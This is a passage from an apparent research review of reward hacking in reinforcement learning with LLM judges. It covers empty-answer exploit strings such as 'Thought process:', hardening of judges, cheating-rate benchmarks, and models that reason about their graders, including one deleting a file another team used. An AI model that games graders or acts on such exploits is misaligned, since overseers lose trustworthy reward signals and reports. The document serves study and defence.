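Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with one exploit blocked by an automatic rule, as if a developer had patched it. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while FPR alone predicted it in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the exploit that had originally won, exploitation was delayed by only 10 and 20 steps, because another exploit took its place. These policies had 13 other planted exploits, so a patch might delay exploitation longer in a policy that starts with fewer.

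The failed prediction involved a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers, so the notice was rewarded barely more often than an ordinary attempt, and the share of answers using it stayed flat.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Policies never exploited a judge on the easy problems. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems. Early in training, the judges were equally lenient on both sets, accepting 14.7% of exploit responses on each.

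The same reward has a larger effect when success is rare. For a group of eight answers, of which the judge accepts a share q, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The factor of 7/8 comes from a slightly different way of calculating the standard deviation and lowers the result by about 6%. Early in training, exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. The advantage is about 1.9 at q = 0.2 and 0.7 at q = 0.64, so an accepted exploit pushed the policy more than two and a half times as hard on the hard problems.

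The size of the push is only part of the explanation, because the judge also rejects the exploit some of the time, and each rejection makes it less likely. Leaving out the factor of 7/8, an accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a rejected one has −√(q/(1 − q)). Weighting these by the probability of acceptance and rejection gives the exploit's average advantage:

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

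An exploit's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. For the invented exploit, which has a false positive rate of 63%, the average advantage is about +1.1 on hard problems and −0.02 on easy ones. The policy would gain nothing by switching to the exploit on easy problems, because honest attempts already pass about as often.

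Lyu and colleagues multiply this average by the propensity to get the *expected-advantage score*. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993. The improvement came mostly from the easy problems, where some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 but did not spread.

However, training on easy problems does not guarantee that the policy will avoid exploits. An exploit accepted 90% of the time would still have a positive average advantage on those problems. Difficulty also may not explain the whole difference between the two sets, because they came partly from different sources and the team did not train on hard and easy problems from a single source.

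### Exploitation without planted habits

The three control runs, which had no planted exploits, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Another run without planted exploits, against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, produced only five exploit responses out of 76,800. These judges had serious flaws, but this policy wrote the relevant strings too rarely to benefit from them. Even if the judge accepted every exploit, the policy at its natural rate would collect only about eight rewards for them over 300 steps, while policies in the main runs had needed hundreds.

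The experiments give strong evidence about which of several available exploits spreads first, but much less about whether a policy will come across one by itself. They also used only one small policy, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The figure of 1.92 is specific to this set-up. A larger batch would contain more rewarded exploits per step, but each would have less weight in the update.

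Other policies have found exploits that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that Zhao and colleagues discovered "Thought process:" only because a training run had collapsed onto it, and that Li and colleagues saw five of ten runs on MATH collapse. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their hybrid grader, which used R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B alongside the rules, and the policy learned to fool it. According to the survey, the reward diverged from true performance near step 450, well after Lyu and colleagues' runs would have ended.

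Several differences could explain why those policies succeeded. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used 7-billion-parameter policies without instruction tuning, while Lyu and colleagues used a smaller, instruction-tuned one. The prompt may also matter. Zhao and colleagues told their policy to solve the problem and "give your thought process", which makes "Thought process:" a natural way to begin a response. Nobody has tested whether the collapse would have happened with a different prompt.

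Whether a policy finds a judge's errors also depends on how long it trains. Gupta and Joshi note that the policies Wang, Hao and colleagues trained with planted judge biases took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit those biases. A run of 300 steps without exploitation is therefore only weak evidence that a run of several thousand would also be free of it.

A policy may also reach an exploit gradually. Froger and colleagues watched an agent learn to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions until they overwhelmed an early version of the Gaia2 judge. The untrained agent may never have written the final version of those strings. If the judge accepts a mild version of an exploit, training makes that version common, and the policy can then reach more extreme variants from it. Liu and colleagues' policies could have developed their long refusals with invented rules in the same way.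 Measuring exposure would give little warning of such an exploit, because developers can measure it only for patterns that they have thought of and that the untrained policy already produces.

### Random errors and repeatable errors

Every grader makes mistakes, and policies often learn well despite them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the grader. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures for a whole group of answers.

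With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the score with an uncorrupted grader, and at 30% it was about two points lower. Performance fell substantially at 40% and above. (The estimates are rough: at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.)

A policy trained with GRPO can still learn when the rewards in some groups are reversed. Reversing a group's rewards changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its correct value. At p = 0.2, the average is 60% of the correct value, so it still moves the policy in the right direction.

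A similar calculation applies to graders that make independent mistakes on individual answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models these mistakes with two fixed rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers at random and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong answer receives 0.2, regardless of its kind or wording. The policy can therefore raise its average reward only by being right more often.

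An LLM judge's errors depend on the text it reads. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on ordinary answers but accepts "{" 63% of the time. Before training, its error rate is close to zero because the policy hardly ever writes "{". But a policy that solves 20% of its problems could more than triple its reward by answering every problem with "{".

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained policies on long sums of decimal numbers, with a grader that was correct except for one deliberate flaw. The table shows the percentage of new problems each policy solved after training.

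| Flaw in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors reduced both policies' accuracy somewhat, but errors that depended on the response reduced it far more. The two trigger words also had different effects because they led to different behaviour. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of a genuine solution. Soon the grader accepted everything they wrote, and they stopped improving. Policies rewarded for "python" began writing code they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number, and so unlearned the arithmetic.

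The "python" flaw was harmless in two other tests, and both results fit Lyu and colleagues' account. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word during training, so it learned as if the grader had no flaw. The original policies also didn't exploit the flaw when the grader accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time. This is probably because honest answers began to pass more than half the time, so wrong answers containing "python" then earned less than the average response.

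A grader's errors can also be repeatable without following a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers to factual questions. It always gave the same verdict on the same wrong answer to the same question, but an answer's wording did not predict whether it would pass. By the end of training, the policies had memorised which wrong answers passed for individual training questions. The grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to those questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new ones, no more than chance.

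Patterns carried over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to questions it had not seen, in all eight runs. Wrongful rejections spread too. In another experiment, Yue and Vance rewarded policies for answering correctly or admitting that they did not know, and changed the verdicts on just 12 of 750 training questions, all about the capitals of former states. The trained policy refused to name 90% of the former capitals it had known when the grader rejected the correct answers to these questions, compared with 5% when the grader accepted them. Empty answers carry over especially easily, because "Thought process:" fits any question equally well.

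In their main experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the policy met a problem, and they say that these experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". They also replaced the unit tests with real LLM judges in two runs. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This is how exploitation would look, but they ran each judge only once and did not identify an exploit.

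Random errors can also do harm. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers did more damage than reversing them for 10% of whole groups, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. Policies also differ in how much error they tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B learned almost normally with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the reassuring results may be less general than they look.

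*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the optimistic case with real judges. It describes training with 12 different judges on tasks marked against rubrics, but includes no dedicated test for reward hacking. On one of its benchmarks, PRBench, answers grew longer with every training judge, until between 35% and 96% of them hit the length limit. The paper acknowledges that the extra length could be useful detail, padding or exploitation.

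*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a clearer positive result, because an exact verifier scored every response during training. The policy had to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. Training with an LLM judge raised the policy's true score from 0.731 to 0.865, nearly as much as training with the exact verifier. Training with a simple grader that rewarded correct features but did not penalise extra ones led the policy to pad its list. That grader's score rose to 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. The judge was a good enough grader over these 150 steps, but the padding shows how quickly a policy can exploit leniency it can find.

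Developers could not have told these two runs apart by their rewards alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of a policy's answers early in training and 60% later, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 30% to 25%. The reward has risen, but the policy has become worse. The paper shows that the training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict and update, would look the same if all the accepted answers had been correct. Detecting the decline therefore requires outside information about correctness. A person who sees thousands of responses reading "Thought process:" can immediately tell that they are wrong, but a second judge may also accept wrong answers, as gpt-oss-120b did with the refusal policy's invented rules.

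## Whether protection depends on the judge's strength relative to the policy's

A stronger judge is an obvious remedy for one that accepts wrong answers. When a judge reads the policy's text, whether a wrong answer passes depends on how well the policy writes misleading text and how well the judge resists it. On this view, protection depends on the judge's strength relative to the policy's, so a judge that is safe with today's policy may be unsafe with a stronger one later.

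The claim is that the chance of exploitation depends only on the difference between the judge's robustness R and the policy's ability A, and falls as R − A grows. If so, a given policy should exploit stronger judges less often, and a given judge should fail more often against stronger policies. A weak policy should rarely succeed against a much stronger judge.

The claim is useful only if developers can measure R and A before training. If a judge counts as robust whenever the policy fails to fool it, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. Developers therefore need substitutes they can look up, such as parameter counts or benchmark scores, but these are poor.

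### Four quantities

"Strength" covers at least four quantities here. The judge's strength includes its accuracy on ordinary answers and its robustness to answers selected to fool it. The policy's strength includes its *exploit-finding ability*, which is how readily it can produce an output that the judge wrongly accepts in a given number of attempts. It also includes the policy's *disposition*, which is how often it exploits the judge when it can, instead of attempting the task.

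The last two are easy to confuse because both affect how likely the policy is to write a particular exploit. A policy may be unlikely to write one because the exploit is too complicated for it to produce, or because the policy has a strong habit of solving the problem. A more capable model could be able to produce the exploit and still have the same habit.

A single gap does not describe all four quantities well, because the experiments show several of them moving separately and some moving in opposite directions.

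### Larger and more accurate judges

Zhao and colleagues tested their ten empty answers on seven sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table compares accuracy on VerifyBench, agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts (Cohen's kappa), and how often each judge accepted the empty answers. The paper gives average acceptance rates for the 7B and 72B judges and describes the rest of the trend in words.

| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with GPT-4o | Empty answers accepted |
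|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 55.2% | 0.10 | Fewest of all |
| 1.5B | 84.0% | 0.83 | Many more |
| 3B | 88.4% | 0.81 | Many more |
| 7B | 89.1% | 0.85 | 12.6% |
| 14B | 92.4% | 0.92 | Few |
| 32B | 93.3% | 0.90 | More again |
| 72B | 94.3% | 0.89 | 66.8% |

Accuracy improves with every increase in judge size, but robustness does not. The 0.5B judge accepts the fewest empty answers, but it is close to useless as a grader, and a judge that replied NO to almost everything would produce similar figures. The 72B judge is the most accurate of the seven, yet it accepts empty answers more than five times as often as the 7B judge.

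Other model families show different patterns. LLaMA3-8B accepted the same ten answers 76.9% of the time on average and LLaMA3-70B 80.6%, so a ninefold increase in size made little difference. Li and colleagues measured how often at least one of the ten fooled a judge. On AIME problems, this happened 86.1% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 32.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. On the multi-subject questions the larger judge did worse, at 45.6% compared with 28.2% for the smaller one.

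Training seems to matter more than size. Multi-sub RM, one of the specialised judges, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 answers graded by Qwen2.5-72B. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it accepted empty answers only 1.1% of the time on average and was slightly more accurate on VerifyBench than the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Li and colleagues' larger pools of strings fooled it more often, but still on only 2–11% of problems, depending on the test set.

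The experiments by Lyu and colleagues show the same thing during training. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy never exploited xVerify-0.5B, a judge a third of its size, in six runs, three of them on hard problems. It did exploit Qwen2.5-7B, a judge almost five times its size, in both runs where the team had planted only "{" and "Thought process:". These policies had learned the exploit strings beforehand, so the comparison is only weak evidence about which policies would discover them unaided. But it does rule out parameter count as a measure of R.

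A judge's accuracy does not predict its resistance to exploitation any better. When Lyu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B with the less accurate model it came from, policies exploited the more accurate judge more often. They note that Huang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their own training runs, where the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier but not the original model. Each of Lyu and colleagues' comparisons used the same starting policy for both judges, so the starting policy's ability cannot explain the difference.

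Even a direct measurement of robustness depends on which attacks it includes. Li and colleagues' pools of strings fooled General-Verifier on less than 4% of problems in every test set, but fooled Omni-Judge on almost all the mathematics problems. However, the team had found those strings by searching against other judges. In a separate test on MATH, text imitating a chat template fooled General-Verifier 32% of the time, while the judge still accepted 99% of correct answers. Policies also hacked their reward when it came from General-Verifier. A developer who saw only the first result would have considerably overestimated General-Verifier's R.

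There is still good evidence that a larger judge can help. Liu and colleagues trained three policies against judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that scored answers without reasoning. With the larger judges, reward hacking generally began later, and the policies reached a higher score from the reference judge before it began. A developer who stopped training early enough would therefore have ended up with a better policy. But by the end of training, every policy was severely hacking its judge, whatever the judge's size.

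The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues support the same conclusion, since the weaker judge gave far more undeserved credit. In both cases, the answers were open-ended, and a judge could err by not checking their content carefully. Larger models may be better at such checking without being better at rejecting a stray symbol. This would reconcile the results, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of error across the same range of judges.

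### More reasoning by the judge

Developers can also strengthen a judge by letting it reason for longer. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on the reference judge's written reasoning at three levels of effort. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per answer. The table compares them with some of the team's other judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on 738 ordinary answers, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge and 0 is chance.

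| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, taught to reason without the reference judge's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Worse hacking than with medium effort |
| 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
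| 4B, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics, which the reference judge had written for each request, had the highest agreement, but policies still learned to exploit it. The 4B judge with high effort had lower agreement than either 14B judge, yet policies trained with it kept improving according to the reference judge. So the team could not have predicted from agreement on ordinary answers which judge would give the better result in training.

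More effort did change the outcome. Policies reached high rewards fastest with the low-effort judge and exploited it more severely than the medium-effort one. (The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, 125,000 against about 165,000 for the others, which may account for some of the difference.)

But the rising scores at high effort reflected an exploit rather than protection. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama policy trained with the 4B high-effort judge, they found the refusals based on invented rules. The judges that reasoned less had rewarded outputs that the reference judge scored poorly, so checking those outputs with a stronger model would have exposed the problem. With the high-effort judge, the policy learned an exploit that the stronger model also accepted, so in this case the extra reasoning made the exploitation harder to detect.

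Reasoning can also reduce robustness. Zhao and colleagues let two judges from the same model family reason before ruling and took the majority of five verdicts. The average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, and its rate on the multi-subject questions fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. But Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Both are general-purpose models that, unlike Liu and colleagues' judges, were not trained to reason as judges.

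### Weak policies against strong judges

Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 without having trained against either, which would be unlikely if exploitation depended only on the gap in strength between judge and policy. The most successful policy was also not clearly the most capable one. The team trained another policy from Qwen3-4B, which they chose because it performs strongly for its size, but that policy was less successful than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard.

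Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch without training a policy. They searched for strings that made a 3B Llama judge say "Yes", then added them to a test of LMUnit, a 70B model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The test used 100 answers that RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, lists as the worse of two. The share of these answers scoring 4 or higher rose from 37.7% without the strings to an average of 80.9% with them. This is a small test of one model from the same broad family as the 3B judge, but it shows that an attacker can be much smaller than the judge.

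Training explains much of this. The policy changes after every batch, while the judge stays fixed and cannot learn from its mistakes. The judge also has to be right about every text the policy might write, but the policy does not have to predict which texts will fool the judge or represent why they work. Its ability to find exploits therefore depends heavily on the number of scored attempts, which a measure of its general ability leaves out.

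A policy with greater general ability can even be less likely to exploit the judge. If its answers to a set of problems pass 80% of the time, an exploit that the judge accepts 63% of the time has an average advantage of about −0.4, so training discourages it. With the same judge, training encourages that exploit in a weaker policy whose answers pass only 20% of the time. The same effect helps explain why easy problems led to no exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

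This advantage disappears if developers give the better policy harder problems, which they have reason to do because it learns little from problems it can already solve. The policy's ability relative to the problems and its strength relative to the judge then both matter. Li and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted even when they trained a more capable 7B policy.

Raw counts of the judge's mistakes can also mislead when the policies differ in ability. Suppose two policies each write 10,000 answers. The weaker one gets 8,000 wrong, the stronger one gets 4,000 wrong, and the judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers from each. The judge then makes 400 mistakes with the weaker policy and 200 with the stronger. The count halves only because the stronger policy solved more problems, and the judge is equally easy to fool in both cases.

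None of these studies varies the strength of the policy and the judge together at frontier scale. Liu and colleagues come closest, with three policies and four sizes of non-reasoning judge. But their policies have only 4 to 8 billion parameters and come from three model series, so differences between them may reflect behavior learned in earlier training as much as ability. A cleaner test would use several sizes of policy and several sizes of judge, each from a single family, and adjust the problems so that every policy started with the same success rate.

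### Whether a policy uses the exploits it can find

A policy able to exploit its judge might still not do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI had more trouble than expected getting models to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the instructions explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Those instructions revealed that there was something to find but could not have added much programming skill, so the models could probably have used many of the exploits all along. In fine-tuning experiments, learned hacking generalized to other coding problems much more readily in the GPT-OSS family than in Qwen3.

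Recent commercial models differ even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

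Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places in the ranking. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the two companies also make the top performers on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects. If ability alone led models to cheat, their models should have ranked near the bottom.

The article also describes a second test, CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok on both tests, but its rate is nearly three times as high on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can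 sometimes control the tendency to cheat. Such an instruction can change a model's disposition without changing its ability.

These rates reflect ability as well as disposition, because a model that can do the task honestly has less to gain by cheating, and a model that never notices a shortcut can't take it. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers much more than fooling a judge with text, including tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The ranking is good evidence that disposition can vary separately from ability, but it doesn't predict how often each model would mislead an LLM judge during training.

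A stronger model might also generalise a bad habit more widely once it has learned one. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes fine-tuning models to hack tasks where doing so caused little harm. Afterwards, successful hacking on tasks where it would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The hacking generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. However, all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure. The measure also counted only successful hacks, so the larger model may have been better at hacking rather than more inclined to try.

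### Policies that reason about their graders

Training can change a policy's disposition as well as its skill. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI and Apollo Research in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a late training checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

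Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model might behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure this tendency, because a model can act on a belief that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief itself. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that described what graders reward. For one copy, the grader preferred a certain feature f, for instance building a list in one line of Python, while another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite, a longer loop. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. They then measured

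grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy used the one-line form in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that had only become more aware of one-line lists, or thought everyone liked them, would not reliably side with the grader in both copies.

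The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could complete its task only by breaking that promise. Here too, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

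To check their method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its grader gap on the list-building test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking less strongly.

These experiments concerned coding style and honesty and did not test whether a policy would write text to mislead an LLM judge. They also came largely from one training run, in which the model's abilities were presumably growing along with its attention to the grader. But they suggest how exploitation could begin sooner. The small policies that learned to write "Thought process:" had to produce it by chance before training could reinforce it. A policy that already reasons about what its judge will accept could try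 such exploits deliberately, so they would appear more often from the start.

Højmark and colleagues also cite the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This figure measures only awareness, since a model can recognise that a grader exists and still do what the user asked.

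A policy's good disposition is therefore an unreliable substitute for a robust judge. Training against a judge that accepts wrong answers can teach the policy to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task. Tests of disposition may miss this change, because a reward-seeking model that expects a test to reward honesty has a reason to be honest during it. A low cheating rate may mean only that the model correctly worked out what the test was grading, not that it would avoid exploits elsewhere.

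## Strengthening the judge and restraining the optimisation

Because a policy's good behaviour cannot replace a robust judge, developers can try to make the judge more robust or change the training so that the policy exploits it less. Either approach can help even if the judge is still imperfect.

### The case for a good enough judge

The definition of soundness covers every possible prover, but a training run produces one policy in a limited number of steps. A judge that would fail against an unlimited attacker might not fail during that run.

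The judge also does not have to catch every exploit under GRPO, because on average GRPO discourages an exploit that passes less often than the policy's other answers. This protection fails on problems the policy never solves. If the judge rejects an exploit there, the whole group fails and the exploit receives no penalty, but if the judge accepts it, the exploit receives a large advantage.

Some training with real judges has gone well. Plesner and colleagues trained one policy with a 30-billion-parameter judge and another with unit tests, and the first performed nearly as well as the second. But the judge only had to read a program and its tests and predict whether each test would pass. Plesner and colleagues caution that its errors may not resemble those of judges that mark against rubrics in other fields. They could also check its verdicts throughout training by running the tests, whereas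 developers often use a judge because they have no such check.

At best, therefore, we can claim that exploitation stays rare for a particular judge, policy, set of problems and amount of training. Experiments can support that claim only to the extent that they resemble the training that follows.

### Teaching a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the weakness they found by adding examples of it to a judge's training data. They began with the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM, one of the specialised judges. For 20,000 of these questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence. In one case, this sentence said only that the solution required the mode, median and average of some donations. The team labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers and checked that none matched the ten empty answers they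 planned to use as a test. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on all 180,000 examples and called the resulting judges Master-RMs.

The first three judges in the table use the same 7B base model. The "empty answers" columns give the share of empty answers that each judge accepted, first on average and then for its worst combination of answer and test set. Agreement with human graders is measured by Cohen's kappa.

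| Judge | Empty answers, average | Empty answers, worst | VerifyBench accuracy | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no grading training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B (180,000 examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B (180,000 examples) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 0.87 |

Master-RM-7B accepted none of the ten empty answers on four of the five test sets, to within rounding. The extra training did not make it reject correct work, and its agreement with human graders was about as high as GPT-4o's. (The human grades cover 500 answers, and Zhao and colleagues did the grading themselves.)

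Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary graded answers, which had already cut acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1%. The 20,000 opening sentences mainly lowered acceptance where it was still high. For example, Multi-sub RM accepted "Thought process:" on 10.9% of the open-ended reasoning questions, while Master-RM-7B accepted it on 2.0%.

Zhao and colleagues concluded from these results that developers can safely use Master-RMs as judges in training, but a later test by Li and colleagues gives reason for more caution. They tried their larger pools of strings on Master-RM-7B, and at least one string fooled it on about 2% of AIME and multi-subject questions, 9% of GSM8K problems and 10% of MATH problems. The rates for Multi-sub RM were nearly the same, between 2% and 11%. So the opening sentences protected the judge against answers like themselves but did very little against other kinds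 of string.

These are ensemble rates, so a policy that repeated one string would get less reward. But the strings came from searches against other models, and a search against Master-RM itself might find better ones. The near-zero figures are good evidence about the ten answers tested and similar ones, but not about every text a policy could write.

### Hardening a judge with the strings that fool it

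Li and colleagues then used their strings to train judges, fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 10,000 examples for each judge. Half the examples were correct answers in untidy formats, labelled Yes. The other half, labelled No, were strings on their own, realistic wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions. To check whether the judges generalised, the researchers trained each one on strings found with models from its own family and tested it on different strings found with models from other families.

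The training carried over very well to the new strings for Qwen3-30B. At least one of them fooled this judge on 98.3% of problems before the training and 0.4% afterwards, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

The same recipe failed for Omni-Judge. The rate fell from 99.1% to zero on its training strings but rose from 30.4% to 32.3% on new ones. On the multi-subject questions, nearly all the remaining failures came from strings that imitate the label in front of the reference answer, a type missing from its training strings. Li and colleagues then sorted the training strings into nine types and weighted them equally, and the rate fell to 10.0%.

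Adding more strings could also make the judge much worse. With ten training strings covering all nine types, Omni-Judge's rate on new strings was 4.0%. With fifty, 41 of them from two types, the rate was 99.9%, far higher than without hardening. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a developer could not have foreseen such a result from the training examples and would have had to retest the judge after every repair.

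The result of that test depends on how the strings are found. Li and colleagues repeated their original search with a different random seed and found 3,954 new strings. On 10.3% of problems, at least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.4% in the earlier test. Part of the rise may reflect a larger pool, since each added string is another chance to fool the judge. But when the team searched using the hardened judge's own predictions, none of 807 attempts fooled it.

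### Training a policy against the hardened judge

Tests with fixed strings cannot show what a policy will discover on its own, so Li and colleagues also trained policies with the original and the hardened Qwen3-30B as judges. They used GRPO to train a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 problems. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 answers. They ran each condition ten times and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

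| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted, mean per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Accepted answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All answers that were right | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

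On GSM8K, the medians are a better guide than the means because a single run with the original judge accounted for 5,629 of the wrong acceptances.

This is the strongest evidence for hardening, because the policies had to find the exploits themselves. Of the wrong answers the original judge accepted, 88% were empty. Across both sets of problems, the original judge accepted 11,594 empty answers and the hardened judge accepted 74. Li and colleagues say their strings did not cover this exploit, so the hardening worked beyond its own examples.

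But ten runs without a collapse are too few to show that collapse is rare. Even if the true rate were 26%, ten runs would have a 5% chance of showing none. The policy was also tiny by current standards, and the runs with a larger 7B policy used only the original judge. In two of the ten hardened runs on MATH and one on GSM8K, the policy's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average, so removing the undeserved reward did not always keep training healthy.

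A judge that rarely accepts fixed strings can still fail when a policy is trained against it. General-Verifier had done best in the string tests, but when Li and colleagues used it as the judge in another set of runs, all five collapsed, and about half of all the policy's answers were wrong but accepted. The policy exploited the verifier's tendency to supply missing answers, which the string tests had not covered.

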